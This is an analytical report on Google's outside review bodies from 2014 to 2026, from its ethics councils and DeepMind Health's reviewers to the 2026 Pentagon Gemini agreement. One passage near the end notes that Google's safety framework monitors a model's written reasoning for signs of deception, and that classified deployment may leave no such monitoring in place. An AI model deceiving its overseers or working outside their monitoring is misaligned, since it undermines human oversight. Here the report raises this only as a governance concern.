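An invented example shows what difference more power would have made. Suppose the draft policy forbids Google to sell general-purpose face recognition but allows narrow products for approved customers. It does not cover software that identifies people by their voice or the way they walk. A team at Google is developing a system that lets shops recognise returning customers by their walk.

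Under the council's actual design, a member would point out the gap at the first meeting, much as Bryson wanted to do. If Google's staff had overlooked it, they might widen the policy and stop the shop system before its launch, which would be a good result from one day's meeting. If they had left the gap because the system looked profitable, they could thank the members and leave the policy unchanged, and the members might never learn that the system existed. The process would take some staff time and expose Google to the risk that a member resigned in public.

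Suppose the council publishes its recommendations and Google must answer each one within two months. The members recommend that the policy cover every method of identifying people from their bodies or behaviour. Google can still refuse, but it has to give its reasons in public, where employees and civil rights groups can attack them. This might be enough to stop a product of modest value. However, Google might have to reveal some of its plans to competitors and put in writing reasons that someone could later use against it in court. Its staff might also become more careful about what they showed the council. And unless the rules required a specific answer, Google could reply with a general statement about its commitment to privacy.

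A veto over the policy alone would achieve little, because rejecting the draft would leave the shop system under no specific rule. The council would need the power to block products. It could then keep the system off the market until Google closed the gap in its policy, whatever the system was worth. Google would lose sales and would have to pay for much more of the members' time. It would also have to accept their mistakes, such as blocking a tool that tells blind people which friend has entered the room.

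Even then, the veto would have limits. Schuett and colleagues note that the law may restrict how much power a company can hand over, and that a company that defies a binding decision would, at worst, be liable for breach of contract. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which had a budget of $20 million a year. Its power covered content moderation, which is much narrower than deciding what Meta may sell.

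A veto is also of little use to people who do not know what the company is building. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Google's product teams could have bypassed the council in the same way unless the company had agreed to submit every product of a certain kind to it. Such an agreement might have been worth more to the members than extra meetings.

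## Google's other arrangements for outside review, 2014 to 2026

Google had some experience with outside reviewers before 2019. One group, which examined the health business of its sister company DeepMind, had much of the access and independence that critics said the council lacked.

### The right-to-be-forgotten panel

In May 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that people in the EU could ask search engines to remove links to information about them that was "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant". Google soon received tens of thousands of requests, and in July it announced a panel to advise it on how to comply. The panel had ten members, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi Appointed to Google’s Advisory Council* (2014). Two were Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its chief legal officer, David Drummond. The eight outsiders included Jimmy Wales, the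 founder of Wikipedia, and Floridi, whom Google also chose for the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019.

The panel did much of its work in the open. Its February 2015 report followed seven consultations, as Floridi explains in *Should You Have The Right To Be Forgotten On Google?* The outside members received only their expenses and signed no contract or non-disclosure agreement, according to The Next Web's *Google’s advisory committee says no to global right to be forgotten* (2015). One of them said that Schmidt and Drummond took no part in drafting the report (NDTV, *Google-Appointed Panel to Recommend EU Only 'Right to Be Forgotten'*).

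The most disputed question was whether Google should remove links worldwide, as European regulators wanted, or only from its European sites, such as google.de, as Google had chosen to do. The panel sided with Google, as expected, according to The Star's *Google panel backs firm on EU limit to right to be forgotten* (2015). Richard Cumbley, a lawyer at Linklaters, objected that anyone could get round a European removal by switching to another version of the site. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a panel member and former German justice minister, dissented on the grounds that the internet is global and the protection of its users must be global too, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Google panel* reported. Härting (2015), in *Final Report by Advisory Council to Google on „Right to be Forgotten*, counted only three outside members who had not added a dissent of some kind.

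The report had no legal force, and the members' work ended when it was published. Since they agreed with Google on the main point, we can't tell whether Google would have followed advice it disliked. But the panel shows that Google could let outsiders disagree with each other in print. Its task was also easier than the 2019 council's, because a court had already decided that Google must remove some links. The members were arguing about how to obey that ruling rather than what the company should build.

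### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to make sure nobody abused the technology. According to *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (Hurn, 2017), the public learned about the board only from a leak.

DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed but refused to say who was on it or what it discussed. In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whether it would publish anything. "It's an internal board," Hassabis replied, in an exchange reproduced in *Deep Mind* (2018). He said the board had so far mainly educated its members and that nothing major enough to announce had come up. Some members may have come from outside Google, but with no published names, minutes or decisions,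 the board could not reassure anyone who did not already trust the company.

DeepMind's managers then negotiated for more independence from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. In April 2021, seven years after buying DeepMind, Google called off the talks, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

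### The DeepMind Health reviewers

DeepMind Health, founded in February 2016, made Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to patients at risk of sudden kidney damage. Streams needed patient data from Britain's National Health Service, and people were worried about giving such data to a company Google owned, so DeepMind Health recruited nine unpaid reviewers to examine its work.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) described the terms in its second annual report. The reviewers had broad access to the company, signed no non-disclosure agreements, and could hire experts of their choice at DeepMind Health's expense. The company's only condition was that they publish a report every year. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, called the arrangement "very unusual and brave" and knew of only one like it at another company. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, in comments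 collected by the Science Media Centre, urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same.

The reviewers used their budget to commission a legal opinion on the company's use of patient records, a security audit and two studies of how easily hospital staff could misuse or misread Streams. Their first report came out in July 2017, the same week the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind patient details for testing the app. Like the regulator, the reviewers' lawyer had independently concluded that DeepMind's legal role was to process the data on the hospital's behalf.

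DeepMind Health acted on much of the reviewers' advice. It dealt with the minor security flaws the audit had found, published its new hospital contracts and did far more to involve patients, an area the reviewers had criticised in their first report. It also agreed to let the reviewers judge it each year against twelve principles of their own, covering matters such as privacy, reasonable profit and competition. But in their second report, the reviewers complained that DeepMind Health still had not explained its relationship with Google clearly to the public.

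Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported in 2017 that the reviewers, despite their access, seemed unsure how the company applied AI to medical records. Some of the confusion may have arisen because the product, Streams, did not use AI at the time.

The panel was in some ways no stronger than the council would have been. By 2018 it was scheduled to meet four times a year, as the council was, and it had no veto. Its members had begun without pay as a sign of independence, but found this unsustainable as the work grew and proposed a fee of £6,157 a year. DeepMind kept the final say over new appointments and asked for five working days' notice before reviewers published anything outside the annual report. But the reviewers had access, money for their own investigations and a right to make their findings public, none of which Walker ever promised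 the council. Those seem to have mattered much more than the number of meetings.

The panel did not survive Google's reorganisation. When DeepMind decided to hand its health business to Google, a person close to the situation said that the panel would close, according to *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, a news report reposted by BIIA. The explanation was that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity, and the business would now be part of a global one. The health team formally joined Google in September 2019 (DeepMind, 2019). The reviewers lost their positions just as the question they had pressed hardest, about the link with Google, became more urgent.

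### What replaced the council

When Google closed the council, it promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions". There is no sign that it set up a successor with a similar brief. The clearest example of outside advice in the following months concerned the celebrity recognition tool, the only face recognition product that Google's executives had agreed to release.

Google commissioned a human rights assessment of its celebrity recognition tool, which helps film, television and sports companies find famous people in their footage. The assessment was done by BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), an organisation that advises companies. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), a short summary published that October, states that Google paid for the work but BSR kept editorial control.

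BSR worked with the product team during development, and Google said it intended to adopt most of BSR's main recommendations. Google would sell the tool only to approved customers in entertainment, media and sport who declared what they wanted it for, and those customers could run it only on professionally filmed material. The database would contain only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting public attention, and anyone in it could ask Google to remove them.

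This is better evidence of influence than anything the council produced. BSR helped turn a general worry about face recognition into conditions of sale. It also acknowledged that Google would have trouble checking whether customers met those conditions, because Google can see little of how customers use the product.

However, the assessment did not cover data on how well the tool worked, which went to a separate review. BSR itself warned that a product like this might recognise people of some races more accurately than others. That was one of the main reasons people had objected to face recognition, and the assessment did not examine the data on it. It also examined one narrow product, whereas the council was going to examine the policy for all of them. The assessment may not have been a response to the council's collapse, because Google's *Respecting rights* says the company asked for it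 before creating the tool, and that request could have come before April 2019.

The same post describes a regular outside check by the Global Network Initiative, which Google helped to found and which promotes free expression and privacy. An independent assessor found that Google was making "good-faith efforts" to follow the Initiative's principles and was improving over time. This was the third such assessment of Google, so the company almost certainly did not create the arrangement to replace the council. The assessor looked at how Google handles matters such as government demands for users' data, and did not judge individual AI products.

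By the mid-2020s much of the argument about outside scrutiny had moved to general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking that promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). Such reporting would let outsiders criticise a model but would not give them a say in whether the company releases it.

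### The 2025 AI Principles

In February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles and removed the pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google now seems to judge doubtful projects by whether their benefits substantially outweigh their harms, a test that the 2018 version applied only to the first of its four exclusions.

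The old exclusions were vague, but employees and outsiders could quote them against the company. They also had some effect, since Google cited them in 2018 when it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. An outsider would find it much harder to show that Google has weighed benefits and harms wrongly, particularly without seeing what it considered.

### A proposal from inside Google DeepMind

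Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop Google from accepting the same terms. He has since left the company and published a long account of the attempt. The account is one participant's version and omits some private conversations, but it describes in unusual detail how a company handles a proposal to limit its own power.

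Turner expected little from petitions or mass resignations. He thought Google could ignore a hundred research engineers but not a few people it would struggle to replace, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private appeal to him, and in March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

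Turner also wrote a 25-page set of rules for contracts. They would have banned choosing targets without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would choose a seven-member review body to advise on each deal. Two seats would go to the cloud business, which had the strongest interest in selling. Members would recuse themselves from their own deals, and no review could delay a contract for more than ten days.

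This would have been an internal body whose advice was not binding. But Turner had planned for the possibility that Google's leaders would override or dissolve it. If they overrode it, the decision would appear in a yearly report to all the company's AI staff. To dissolve it, they would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches it had found. The council had no known protection of this kind, and DeepMind Health's reviewers evidently had too little.

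By Turner's account, Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. Hassabis asked for two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. They referred Turner to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. Google signed its agreement before they gave one.

After DeepMind's bid for independence failed, Hassabis came to think that a governance board would probably not do the right thing in a crisis, and that it was better to have trusted people involved in the decisions. Turner replies that a trusted executive faces the same pressures as a board, and also has shares in the company and friends among its managers. Neither arrangement has a strong record at Google, though the health reviewers did publish two reports that let outsiders see where DeepMind had and had not changed.

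### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026, nearly 600 employees sent an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. News of a signed agreement broke within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It amends an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

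The wording mentions the two uses that worried employees most. It states that Google does not intend its technology for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, and that the technology "should not" be used for either. But experts told Nolan that this creates no enforceable duty for the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave firmer guarantees, though OpenAI had published less of its text and other clauses might weaken those guarantees.

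Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. A spokesperson said Google remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic's refusal had harmed the company.

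Google still reviewed projects internally. In February it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. Reviewers can stop a project like that because they know what it is for. When the military has general access to Gemini on a classified network, Google may never find out how the military uses the model. Google's safety framework discusses monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, but Turner expected the classified servers to be cut off from Google, with nobody there trained to do the monitoring. Under such an arrangement, even a board that could veto contracts would have to make all its decisions in advance.

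### Employees' leverage in 2019 and 2026

In 2019 about 2,500 employees signed the petition against James, and Google dissolved the council within days. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter against the Pentagon agreement eventually received around a thousand signatures, but Google kept the contract. At least two people left over it: Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Dean left later in the summer but has not publicly given the agreement as his reason.

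Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Project Maven, thought layoffs had weakened staff across the industry and that companies now hoped AI might replace some of their engineers. She also said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion. The company closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard about the agreement because Google never clearly told them about it. In 2019, by contrast, Google itself had published the names of the council's eight members.

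The two groups of protesters also asked for very different things. Giving up an unpaid council caused Google some embarrassment but no loss of revenue, whereas refusing the Pentagon would have meant losing a customer that had just shown, with Anthropic, how it treated companies that refused. Even Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his rules, so they could have worked only if Google had been willing to give up the deal. This weakens his inference that, because the final terms were so permissive, no senior figure can have threatened to resign. Google's leaders might have heard such a threat and still feared the government more.

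Earlier protests had some lasting effect. Turner cites press reports from March 2026 that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and its researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic. The officials worried that Google might back out again, but it signed less than six weeks later.
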